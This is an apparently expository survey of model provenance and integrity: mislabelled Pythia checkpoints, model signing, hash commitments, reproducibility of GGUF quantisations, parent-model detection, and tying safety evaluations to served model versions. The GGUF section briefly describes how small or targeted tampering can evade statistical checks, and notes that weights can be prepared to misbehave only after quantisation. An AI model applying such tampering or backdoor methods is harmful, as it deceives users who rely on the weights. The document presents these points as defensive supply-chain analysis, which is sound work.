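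Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and their weights on Hugging Face, and the two can fall out of sync. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared commits on the two platforms for 325 model families with 904 variants. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to reach Hugging Face. In the most common of eight patterns (39.4%), activity on the two sites barely overlapped, often because work continued on one while the other was idle. For example, the Hugging Face repository for one Indonesian language model had no activity for 91 days in the summer of 2020, while on GitHub the developer corrected model names, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. Only a few of these updates reached Hugging Face.

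The study measured when commits happened and did not trace individual changes between GitHub and Hugging Face. Some of the drift must be harmless, because tidying training code does not require new weights. Still, the drift means that a user who finds a bug fix on GitHub cannot assume that the weights on Hugging Face include it. Ajibode and colleagues suggest that owners link each set of weights to a specific code commit.

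### Wrong weights under correct-looking names

Researchers use the Pythia checkpoints to find out when a model learns something. They load the checkpoints in order and test each one, trusting that `step1000` and `step2000` are a thousand training steps apart.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia sizes. Before using any weights, Xun's software hashed every checkpoint and required all the hashes for one model to differ. Pythia-2.8B failed this test because checkpoints with different labels contained identical weights. The files loaded normally, and their sizes would not have revealed the fault. Without the test, Xun would have measured the same weights repeatedly and might have concluded that the model stopped developing early. Xun discarded the affected records and switched to a revision without the fault.

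In principle, anyone could have found these duplicates without downloading any weights. Each branch has a pointer file containing the SHA-256 hash of its weights, so two branches with identical weight files have the same hash.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) traced the fault through five generations of repositories. For each model size, EleutherAI meant to train one model on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and another on a deduplicated version with repeated documents removed. Li found that the three latest generations of the standard 2.8B model were all corrupt, in different ways. In the current repository, `pythia-2.8b`, the weights stored as a single file were the same at every checkpoint. The repository also held weights split into several files, which at each checkpoint were copies of the deduplicated model's weights from the same step. Software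 that loaded the split files would therefore have used different weights from software that loaded the single file.

Xun's test would have passed the split files if they had been the only ones, because each step did differ from the next. To catch them, a researcher has to compare hashes with the deduplicated model's repository. Even that would miss the single-file weights, which were nearly but not exactly the same as the final deduplicated checkpoint. Li detected the resemblance by treating all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity of two such lists, θ and φ:

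cos(θ, φ) = θ·φ / (‖θ‖ ‖φ‖).

A value of 1 means the lists are proportional, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The suspicious weights scored above 0.99 against the final deduplicated model. In the oldest, healthy generation, the standard and deduplicated models scored only about 0.45 against each other.

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that the `step116000` branch of Pythia-1B has held the wrong weights since EleutherAI first uploaded it. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, as they should be, but the checkpoint between them appears to come from another training run. Its hash is unique, so searching for duplicate files doesn't reveal the error. Wang and colleagues follow each model's movement over several checkpoints, so this one file made them exclude six of their 123 starting points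 for the 1B model entirely, along with parts of others.

Pinning a commit hash would not have protected users in any of these cases, because a hash identifies the uploaded files but does not show whether the uploader labeled them correctly. Anyone who pinned `step116000` to its full hash would still have received the wrong files, exactly as EleutherAI had published them.

Claims about training data are the hardest to check. Li originally asked whether `pythia-2.8b-deduped`, whose files are intact, had been trained on the wrong version of the Pile. Li restarted training from the model's first checkpoint, once on each version, and measured how far each run ended from the published weights. With 16 processors, the standard Pile came closer, at a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 for the deduplicated Pile, even though the model is labelled "deduped". The standard Pile also came closer in every other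 set-up that Li tried with both versions. In a control test on the deduplicated 70M model, the deduplicated Pile came closer, which is consistent with that model's label. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. That seems right, since neither run reproduced the published weights and the difference between the two distances was much smaller than either distance.

### How history disappears

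A pinned commit is only useful while the platform still has it. Hugging Face's library includes a function that squashes a branch, replacing its whole history with a single commit. Owners may do this to free the storage taken up by old weight files. The new commit contains the same files, so *t* in the formula above stays the same, but its hash is different because it has no predecessor and a new date. A program pinned to one of the old commits can then fail even though the current files are the ones it was meant to load. Owners can also delete individual weight files from storage, or the entire repository.

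Renaming is usually less disruptive, because Hugging Face forwards requests from the old name to the new one unless someone creates another repository under the old name. Reusing a name can cause confusion, as with EleutherAI's `pythia-14m`. According to its model card, the repository held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile until 27 February 2026. EleutherAI then moved that model to `pythia-14m-deduped` and replaced it with one trained on the standard Pile. In July, the model card for `pythia-14m-deduped` still stated that there was no separate standard version.

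Programs that load `pythia-14m` by name now get a different model than before. *Pythia*, an unsigned web note, says that EleutherAI also replaced the 31M model, and that the two replacements expose a flaw in a published study of random seeds. The study compared training runs that were supposed to differ only in their random starting conditions, but at these two sizes the first run used deduplicated data and the other nine did not. The note identifies the mismatch using the model's full commit hash, which was included in the archived results for the first run and now appears in the history of the deduplicated repository. If the results had given only the model's name, a reader checking them today would probably have looked at the new model and found nothing wrong.

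Older papers may use outdated names for EleutherAI's Pythia models. EleutherAI renamed the models in January 2023 to count all of their weights, some of which the old names had left out. The model once called 800M is now 1B, and the one called 19M is now 70M.

### Keeping copies and checking them

A user's own copy protects against deletion, but cloning a repository with git normally fetches the pointers for its whole history and the weights for only one version. The user has to request older weights separately, and they can be large. The 154 checkpoints that Wang and colleagues stored for Pythia-1B take up 311 gigabytes, while a list of their SHA-256 hashes takes up fewer than 10,000 characters.

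A file's hash is worth keeping even without the file, because it can be used to check copies from elsewhere. A hash published in a paper is better evidence than one in a private notebook, because other people can see that it predates any dispute. It still does not establish who made the file. Cryptographic signatures are used for that purpose.

Some researchers now check the hashes of weight files every time they run a model. *ASCENT* (Zhang, 2026), a study of how language models use external memory, pins every model to a commit. For most of the 17 models, the configuration also lists the size and SHA-256 hash of each weight file. The software hashes the files again before loading them and stops if anything differs. For three Pythia models, the configuration lists only the commit, so the software had no expected hashes to compare against, but the results record the hashes of the files it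 loaded.

Zhang's check would catch a damaged disk, an incomplete download or a colleague who had overwritten a file, but not an error that was already there when Zhang first recorded the hashes, as in the Pythia cases. To find those errors, a researcher needs comparisons like Xun's and Li's. The list also covers only weight files. Adding the tokenizer, template and configuration would take almost no extra work, since these files are tiny by comparison.

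The checks also let Zhang isolate the effect of hardware. With the same weights and software versions, repeat runs on the same type of graphics processor gave identical results. On another type, 124 of 9,600 answers changed, and the score on one group of 80 questions moved by five percentage points.

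## Signatures and copies made from signed weights

A digital signature links a file's hash to its publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature matches the hash. In practice, nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

Signing a model is now easy, and a few large companies do it routinely. But people who run open-weight models on their own computers usually run a quantised copy, often made by somebody other than the developer, and the developer's signature does not cover it.

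### How model signing works

A model is a folder of files that have to fit together, so a useful signature should cover the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a format that does this, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation. The format accepts several types of key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, as the default. With that option, the process goes like this:

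1. The signing program hashes every file in the folder, including the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The developer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity. The certificate soon expires.
4. The program signs the manifest.
5. The signature and certificate go into a public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can quietly remove an entry.
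6. The developer uploads the model with a small signature file, which holds the manifest, the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry.
7. A user downloads everything and tells the program whose signature to expect. The program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature, the identity and the log entry.

One signature covers every file because the manifest contains each file's hash. If someone changes a word in the chat template after step 4, the check fails even though the weights are intact. It also fails if the developer corrects a typo in a signed README, so the developer has to sign again even after changes that do not affect the model's answers. IBM's *Signature verification*, which covers Granite models, tells users to make sure, before they run the check, that they have not added, removed or modified any files.

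The log lets users verify a signature long after the certificate has expired, and it also exposes misuse of a company's name. An insider with the right account can produce a valid signature, and the company will find out only if somebody watches the log, although Sigstore claims that a rogue insider cannot release a model as if the company had signed it. A publisher could also sign a different model for one customer, although Google (2025) similarly claims that any user would get the exact same model. The second signature would appear in the log, where other people could notice it.

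### What a valid signature proves

A successful check shows that someone with access to the named account or key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the model is good, safe or correctly labelled. If EleutherAI had signed the faulty Pythia checkpoints, all of them would have passed, because they were the files EleutherAI had uploaded.

The signer may not be the company that trained the model. For example, NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on NVIDIA's catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is NVIDIA's, so a customer can use it to confirm that the 131-gigabyte download matches what NVIDIA published. To know that Meta made the files, the customer has to trust NVIDIA or compare them with Meta's own.

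The signature also does not record which website supplied the copy. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, points out that a file uploaded to two registries carries the same Sigstore signature on both, and proposes that each registry add its own signature. The source hardly matters to someone who only wants the right bytes, since a mirror is as good as the original, but it matters more to a company that lets its staff install software only from an internal registry.

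If a developer withdraws a signed model because of a flaw, the old files still pass signature verification, so a user who needs a particular version has to check its hash as well as the signature.

A signature does not protect files outside the manifest. The signing program skips git's own files by default, according to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*. That exclusion is harmless, but if a developer left out the chat template, users could not detect an edit to it. Likewise, a signature on an adapter does not cover the base model that the adapter modifies.

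Developers can also sign claims about a model, such as a list of its training data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) suggests that users first decide whose claims they trust, then check the signature, and trust a signer less if one of its claims proves false. This should work reasonably well for benchmark scores, which other people can test, but it is a weak safeguard for claims about training data, because outsiders can rarely detect false ones.

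### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. It later adopted the same signature format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. IBM still calls its signing of Granite models experimental.

Signature checking has lagged behind signing. NVIDIA distributes many models in containers, packages that include the software needed to run them. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that a container automatically compares the files it downloads with expected checksums, but leaves checking the signature to the user. The user has to find the 64-character ID of the configuration in use, look up the matching version label (`bf16-tool-calling-fix` in NVIDIA's example) in a file inside the container, download the model, the signature and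 NVIDIA's certificate, and run the check. These steps check a freshly downloaded copy, so the user still relies on the container's checksums for the copy the container has loaded. The certificate also comes from the same service as the models, so a careful customer would keep an earlier copy of the certificate in case someone took over the service and replaced both.

Large operators have a similar gap. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of computers. A cluster can check signatures on its software before starting a new server, but in KServe's most common set-up, a small program downloads the weights from cloud storage or Hugging Face after that check, and nothing verifies them. The server starts even if somebody has altered the stored files or redirected the model's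 name to another version.

Kliukovkin has proposed that the fetching program compare the weights with an expected hash and check their signature. KServe's developers were still reviewing the idea when the paper came out. Hashing the files as they downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The design checks the files only once, so if the server restarts without a new download, it rereads them unchecked, even though another program on the machine could have changed them.

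*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) narrows this gap by hashing the weights as they load into the memory of the graphics processor that will run the model. The paper reports hashing up to 269 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, which took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.6 billion weights.

### Hash commitments for closed weights

A company that keeps its weights secret can use the same tools. Its customers have no files to check against a signature, but a published hash can help an inspector who gains access later. On the day of release, the company builds a manifest of the model's files, hashes the manifest, and publishes that hash next to the model's identifier in a public log. A year later, an inspector hashes the files the company presents, rebuilds the manifest, and compares its hash with the published one. If they match, the files are the same ones the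 company committed to on the day of release.

The random number that protects a sealed field, such as a filter threshold, is usually unnecessary for a hash of the weights, because nobody can guess billions of secret weights. But if the company were selling an unmodified open-weight model under its own name, outsiders could recognise it by hashing the public files in the same way and comparing the results. Publishing the whole manifest would reveal more, because a separate hash for the tokenizer would show whether the company had reused a public one.

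The inspector has to control the hash calculation. If the company's software displays the expected hash, the inspector learns only that the company knows which hash it published. It would be better for the inspector to bring a hashing program, run it on the files, and then load those files and try some prompts to check that they form a working model. Spoczynski and Melara give a speed of several minutes per 100 gigabytes on an ordinary processor, so hashing a two-terabyte model would take an hour or two.

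A dishonest company could publish hashes of ten different models and show the inspector whichever one looked best. Publishing exactly one hash for each identifier prevents this. An honest company could still fail the inspection if its engineers had deleted the files or split them differently. A hash of the tensors in a fixed order would still match if the files had been split differently, but it wouldn't help if they had been deleted.

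Spoczynski and Melara want to let several parties verify a model without seeing its proprietary weights, using hardware to attest to the hash. The hardware part of their design depends on Intel features that they list as future capabilities. An inspector who found that the hashes matched would still need other evidence that the matching files were used to answer customers' requests.

### Why signing a quantised copy is not enough

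GGUF files show what happens when somebody other than the developer converts the weights. Liu and Tsai describe the conversion as a function,

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*),

where *Q* is the quantised file, *W* the full-precision weights, *θ* the number format of each tensor, *C* the calibration file, and *M* the tokenizer, chat template and other contents. *E* is the build environment: the release of the quantisation program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

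The developer's signature on the original weights, *W*, cannot be used to verify a converted copy, *Q*, because *Q* is a different file with a different hash. The person who made *Q* can sign it so that users can confirm who published it. But a dishonest publisher could alter the model during conversion, and the signature on the altered file would still be valid. The publisher could also sign a false statement that *Q* came from *W*. To check that statement, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

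Volunteers and companies already do this with ordinary software by rebuilding published programs from their source code and comparing the results. Debian, a version of Linux, runs continuous tests in which more than 96% of packages come out identical.

### What the GGUF study measured

Liu and Tsai asked how many popular GGUF files an outsider could rebuild in this way. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each, reading only its header, along with the repository's model card. Their measure is the independent verifiability rate:

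IVR = (files with enough recorded information for an exact rebuild) / (files examined) = 0/198.

None of the 198 recorded the build environment. For 148 of them, that was the only thing missing, since the full-precision weights and any calibration file were obtainable. That count is lenient because a fine-tuned model qualifies as having a source if its parent's weights are public. If the repository itself must contain the full-precision weights, the number falls to 111.

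The zero pass rate measures what publishers write down, and a file with an incomplete record may still be reproducible by someone who guesses the missing settings. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Publishers could have put the details on their model cards, but none did so fully. For 44 of the 198 files, which use simpler or unusual formats, Liu and Tsai have not established that the environment affects the result.

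Liu and Tsai tested reproducibility separately on eight files from four repositories, including the Qwen3.5-0.8B file discussed earlier. The table gives the number of tensors that matched exactly. "Card alone" means using only what the publisher had disclosed. The last two columns give the best match after Liu and Tsai supplied the format of every tensor and the compiler's rounding setting, which were missing from the cards.

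| File | Tensors | Card alone, x86 | Best match, x86 | Best match, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |
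| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

The cards alone were enough to reproduce one of the eight files exactly. Setting the rounding and tensor formats as well produced exact matches for seven files on x86 and five on Arm. For the newer files on x86, the default rounding was already correct, so only the tensor formats had to be set. The card does not list these formats, but anyone can read them in the published file's header. The two near misses on Arm each differed in one tensor, where the program had stored blocks of zeros under different codes, which changed the bytes but not the values.

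The remaining file, the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B, came from an older release of llama.cpp that tailors its code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six set-ups, and the best matched only about half of the tensors. Some combination of computer and compiler may well reproduce the file, but without a record of the original set-up, nobody knows which to try.

These four repositories were unusually promising because they all came from one publisher, bartowski, who releases the full-precision weights and the calibration file and names the llama.cpp release. Seven out of eight is therefore not an estimate for the other 194. For the whole sample, the trial shows only that at least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt by someone willing to guess the environment.

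### When a rebuild does not match

When a rebuilt file doesn't match the published one, a checker cannot tell from the hash whether the publisher used another compiler or tampered with the file. Many GGUF formats store weights in small blocks, each with a scale that converts the stored codes back into numbers. The conversion program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and when two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks. In one test on a 1.5-billion-weight model, changing the rounding setting altered about 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly.

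Liu and Tsai tried to distinguish tampering from rounding statistically. They could detect crude tampering because it changed individual weights much more than rounding did. But if the checker did not know the environment, roughly two million small, scattered edits could go undetected among the model's 1.1 billion quantised weights. None of their statistics detected a targeted change to a small part of the model, though it altered some of the model's answers.

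Exact comparison avoids this problem, since any edit changes the hash. It works only if untampered builds are identical. In that test, they were identical for all four formats once Liu and Tsai switched off the compiler's combined multiply-and-add step on both types of processor. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the step off and 10.744 with it on, a difference within the margin of error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not switch the step off by default.

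Checking only a sample of the file would save work but miss small changes. If a file has *N* blocks, a publisher has altered *m* of them, and a checker rebuilds *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In a large file with 100 altered blocks, rebuilding 1% of the blocks catches the change about 63% of the time. With one altered block, the chance is 1%.

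Liu and Tsai recommend that publishers sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion, including hashes of the full-precision weights and the calibration file. Neither the IETF draft nor CycloneDX's ML-BOM requires the calibration file or a usable description of the environment. Under their proposal, independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post signed results in a public log, so that ordinary users would not have to do so themselves. The chain of verification could extend back to the original developer. For one Qwen2.5 model, Liu and Tsai also converted Alibaba's own weights and reproduced bartowski's full-precision file exactly.

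A successful rebuild verifies the conversion but not the original weights. If the full-precision weights already contain something harmful, a correct conversion reproduces it. Researchers have also shown that someone can prepare weights to misbehave only after quantisation, and the rebuilt file would still match perfectly.

### Fine-tuned models and their parents

Rebuilding works for quantisation because the same program, inputs and settings produce the same file. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat. It needs the training data, which many developers keep private, and even the attempt to retrain Pythia from a published checkpoint did not reproduce the published weights. The maker of a fine-tuned model could sign a statement giving the parent model's hash, but outsiders would normally have to take it on trust.

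Most uploaders on Hugging Face only name the parent model in the base-model tag, and some leave the tag out or get it wrong. A missing tag may be an oversight or an attempt to avoid the parent's licence. Researchers have therefore developed tests that infer a model's relatives from its outputs or weights.

One such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, needs only the models' outputs. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 160 pairs of models in which one descended from the other and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test found 146 of the related pairs and wrongly matched one of the unrelated pairs, for a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 91.3%. Precision would be far lower in a search of all of Hugging Face. At one false match per 2,400 comparisons, checking one model against two million others would produce about 800 false matches, although a rate estimated from one error is very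 uncertain.

A related task is to recognise a known model from its answers alone. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected four answers to each of 20 prompts and compared them with stored answers from 115 models. They picked the right model 81% of the time, or 90% with a trained classifier. Sampling settings make this difficult. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more, on average, than switching to another model in the same family. Every tested model was among the 115, so the results do not show how the method would handle a new, unlisted fine-tuned copy.

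### Which model came first

Li and colleagues determine which of two related models is the parent by comparing their weights with those of a third model from the same family, called the witness. When two companies fine-tune the same parent, their training usually moves the weights in unrelated directions, so the paths from the parent to its two children are nearly at right angles. The paths from one child to its parent and to its sibling point in more similar directions, because both begin by undoing that child's own training. For each candidate, the test measures the cosine of the angle between the paths to the other candidate and to the witness, and it identifies the candidate with the smaller cosine as the parent.

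Let *ρ* be the cosine of the angle between the changes that produced the child and the witness, and let *λ* be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Then

cosine at the parent = *ρ*,

cosine at the child = (*λ* − *ρ*) / √(*λ*² + 1 − 2*λρ*).

For unrelated changes of equal size, *ρ* is 0 and *λ* is 1, so the cosine is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at the child. In real language models, the cosines averaged 0.02 and 0.55. The test gives the right answer whenever *ρ* is less than *λ*/2. It can fail if the child barely changed or if both models learned similar things. For example, if the child moved a tenth as far as the witness and *ρ* is 0.1, the cosine is 0.1 at the parent and 0 at the child, so the test mistakes the child for the parent.

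Li and colleagues ran the test on 176 language models from 16 families. It identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of comparisons with one witness, and in 99.4% when they averaged over all available witnesses. SmolLM2-135M, a family of very small models, accounted for 34 of the 73 errors with a single witness. A variant of the method found the original base model in all 16 families. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

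Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the model cards, so an unknown number of the method's apparent errors could be mistakes in the cards, and some of its apparent successes could be wrong. They also started with families of models known to be related. Someone investigating an unlabelled upload has to find its family first, and needs at least one more member to use as a witness. The method still worked well after they converted the weights to 8-bit numbers and back, but they did not test it on deliberately disguised models. Reordering the intermediate values inside a network, which leaves its outputs unchanged, would probably make the method fail. Tse and colleagues are similarly cautious about watermarks and fingerprints that developers build into a model to make copies traceable, which they consider harder to maintain in open-weight models than in models behind an API.

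Merged models have more than one parent. When Li and colleagues combined two fine-tuned models from the same family, the test still placed the merge after the family's base model at least 95% of the time, but it does not identify the two models that went into it. They make no claim about merges across families. A good record would help more here than it does for fine-tuning, because a merge is a calculation and involves no further training. In the simplest case, the new weights are

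*θ* = *aθ*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*)*θ*<sub>2</sub>,

where *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are the parents' weights and *a* is the share of the first. Anyone with the parents' hashes, the value of *a* and the name and release of the merging software could download both parents, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published file.

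## Linking an evaluation result to a version

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report that includes the results of their safety tests. Suppose a card states that the model refused 99% of a set of dangerous requests. A customer who uses the model today can expect roughly the same result if four premises hold:

1. The developer ran the test on an artefact whose identifier will always refer to that artefact.
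2. The name that the customer sends to the service refers to the same artefact.
3. The service is running that artefact now.
4. The remaining differences between the test and the service, such as the system prompt and filters, do not affect what the test measured.

In symbols, let *a* be the artefact that the developer tested, *n* the artefact that the service's name refers to, and *r* the artefact that the service runs. If *S*(*x*, *c*) is the expected score of artefact *x* in set-up *c*, then

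*S*(*r*, service) = *S*(*n*, service) = *S*(*a*, service) = *S*(*a*, test).

The three equalities follow from premises 3, 2 and 4, in that order. Without premise 1, nobody can say which artefact *a* is. If any premise fails, the published score may still be right, but the test no longer gives the customer a reason to believe it.

Abraham and Bucknall use the term "chain of custody" for a link between the evaluated model and the served one that outsiders can check. All four premises can be true of a service even if its customers cannot check any of them. Outsiders can examine premises 1 and 2 largely by reading what developers publish, but they need to run experiments on the service to examine premises 3 and 4.

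### What an evaluation record needs

Interpreting a score requires more than the names of the model and the benchmark. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta. Different evaluation programs gave it scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Someone who saw only the two scores might think the weights had changed.

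A score also depends on the form of the questions. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gives o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version that requires the model to find all the correct answers. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

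Evaluators may also have good reasons to vary the prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring all models' answers the same way but allows different prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators who refine a prompt over several runs should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

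The table compares three formats. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for written reports on chemical and biological risks. Every Eval Ever is a machine-readable format with a public database. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a small file that anyone can propose adding to a model's repository. This format was still a work in progress in March 2026.

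| A record should give | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | Hugging Face file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Required, with whether it is the deployed version | Developer, model name and means of access | No field |
| Benchmark | Number of questions, departures from the recommended method | Benchmark details | Dataset and task; dataset commit optional |
| Prompts | Description; examples if possible for full marks | Optional, for each question | Free-text notes |
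| Tools | Required | Recorded for tests of agents | Free-text notes |
| Sampling settings | General strategy; temperature for full marks | Separate fields, left out if unknown | Free-text notes |
| Safeguards on or off | Required | Free-form details | Free-text notes |
| Logs | One example question and answer | Optional, for each question | Optional link |
| Date | No criterion | Optional | Optional |

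A record should also give the commit of the evaluation code, since a difference in software caused the LLaMA discrepancy.

STREAM does the most to establish premises 1 and 2, because its version criterion covers whether the tested model was identical to the deployed one. But the criterion does not require a name that customers can use. In STREAM's sample text for an imaginary model called Apex 2.7, the developer gives a timestamp for each tested version and states that one of them is identical to the public release. This would earn full marks on the criterion, yet a customer choosing between several API identifiers would have to guess which one the developer meant.

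The Hugging Face file requires only a dataset, a task and a number. It has no field for the model commit that the evaluator tested. If an owner replaced a repository's weights, as EleutherAI did with `pythia-14m`, an old score could stay on the new model's page. An evaluator can prevent this by putting the full commit hash in the notes. The number's scale can also be unclear. The guide's two examples are 20.90 and 0.412, presumably a percentage and a fraction.

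Labels such as "verified" can describe either how an evaluation ran or who reported the results. On Hugging Face, the verified badge means that the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service using the program Inspect. On the site of EvalEval, the research coalition behind Every Eval Ever, a verified checkmark means that an organisation submitted the results through its own account.

### Missing and incorrect entries

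Most published results include very little of this information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They looked for only two settings for ordinary benchmarks, temperature and maximum answer length, and a few more for agent tests. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

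For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the gaps may come from the way Reuel and colleagues collected the data, since leaderboards often leave out details that appear elsewhere. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Without the settings, readers usually cannot tell whether the organisations tested different versions or only used different prompts.

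A complete record can also be wrong. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) examines a comparison of two prompts for describing chest X-rays. The plan called for 300 requests to five families of models. The 60 requests to Claude were labeled as prompt A or B, but the program had sent a third prompt, C, every time. The log also listed two empty files as successful answers. Kozłowski could correct some of the arithmetic but could not recover a comparison that was never run, and withdrew the benchmark's original claims.

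The program that runs a test can avoid this kind of error by recording the text it sends instead of copying a label from the plan. Kozłowski also recommends logging the time, the service's address, and both the model identifier the evaluator requested and the one the provider reported in its reply. If the evaluator requested an alias, the reply may show which snapshot the alias pointed to. The reported identifier is only the provider's claim, but it is easy to record.

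### The Silent Updates study

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could connect developers' safety evaluations to the models on sale. They covered nine developers with their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services. One rater answered 29 questions about each developer, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked every score to a passage of evidence. A separate set of four questions covered the hosts. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not rescore the companies. When every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples.

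The developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer does | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
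| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider trace an API response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Having only one rater is a weakness, although most of these questions leave little room for judgement. For example, anyone can check whether a system card contains an API identifier. It is unclear whether three or four developers document changes in the behaviour of existing models, because the paper gives four in the text and three in the brackets right after it. Either way, most of the nine developers do not document such changes, although eight keep a changelog.

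### Which snapshot did the developer test?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives separate safety scores for several variants, labeled `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking`. API customers can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card does not connect the two sets of names, so an auditor who wants to repeat a test on the evaluated model cannot be sure which dated snapshot to use. The published documentation therefore does not satisfy premise 1, even if OpenAI's own records identify the tested files exactly. OpenAI could fix this by printing the API identifier beside each column of results.

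An evaluation that gives only an alias doesn't identify the release tested. Customers can send the name `deepseek-chat` to the service, but ten releases have used it. If the evaluator also gives the date, a reader can look up the release in DeepSeek's changelog. Michaelov and colleagues recommend reporting the approximate version and the date for this reason, and note that these mainly help readers see when they should not assume the same behaviour. They would also like providers to keep old versions available for a reasonable period, since nobody can repeat a test on a retired model.

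Anthropic is the only developer that named the snapshot it evaluated. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and Anthropic promises that the weights behind that model's identifier won't change. Abraham and Bucknall say this partly meets their criterion, because some results in the card come from other snapshots, but their yes-or-no scoring gives it a full point.

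Abraham and Bucknall's finding that no outsider can trace a response to its evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the question. In their scoring guide, the question is whether someone can map the API model to a published evaluation using public information. A customer of Opus 4.7 can arguably do that by combining the card with the documentation and taking Anthropic's word for both. In the body of the paper, they set a stricter standard, closer to premises 3 and 4, which requires a way to verify that the served weights, system prompt and filters match those in the evaluation. The count is clearly zero out of nine on the strict reading but might be one on the loose reading. The strict reading is the right one for an auditor who does not want to rely on the company's statements, but the zero does not mean that every developer leaves customers equally uninformed.

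Abraham and Bucknall consulted many of these documents in May 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and their OpenAI example was already nine months old. Newer cards may link results to versions more clearly. Undated names have made matching easier in one respect, since a reader who knows the name GPT-6 Astra knows to request `gpt-6-astra`. But the name doesn't show whether OpenAI tested the released weights or an earlier checkpoint.

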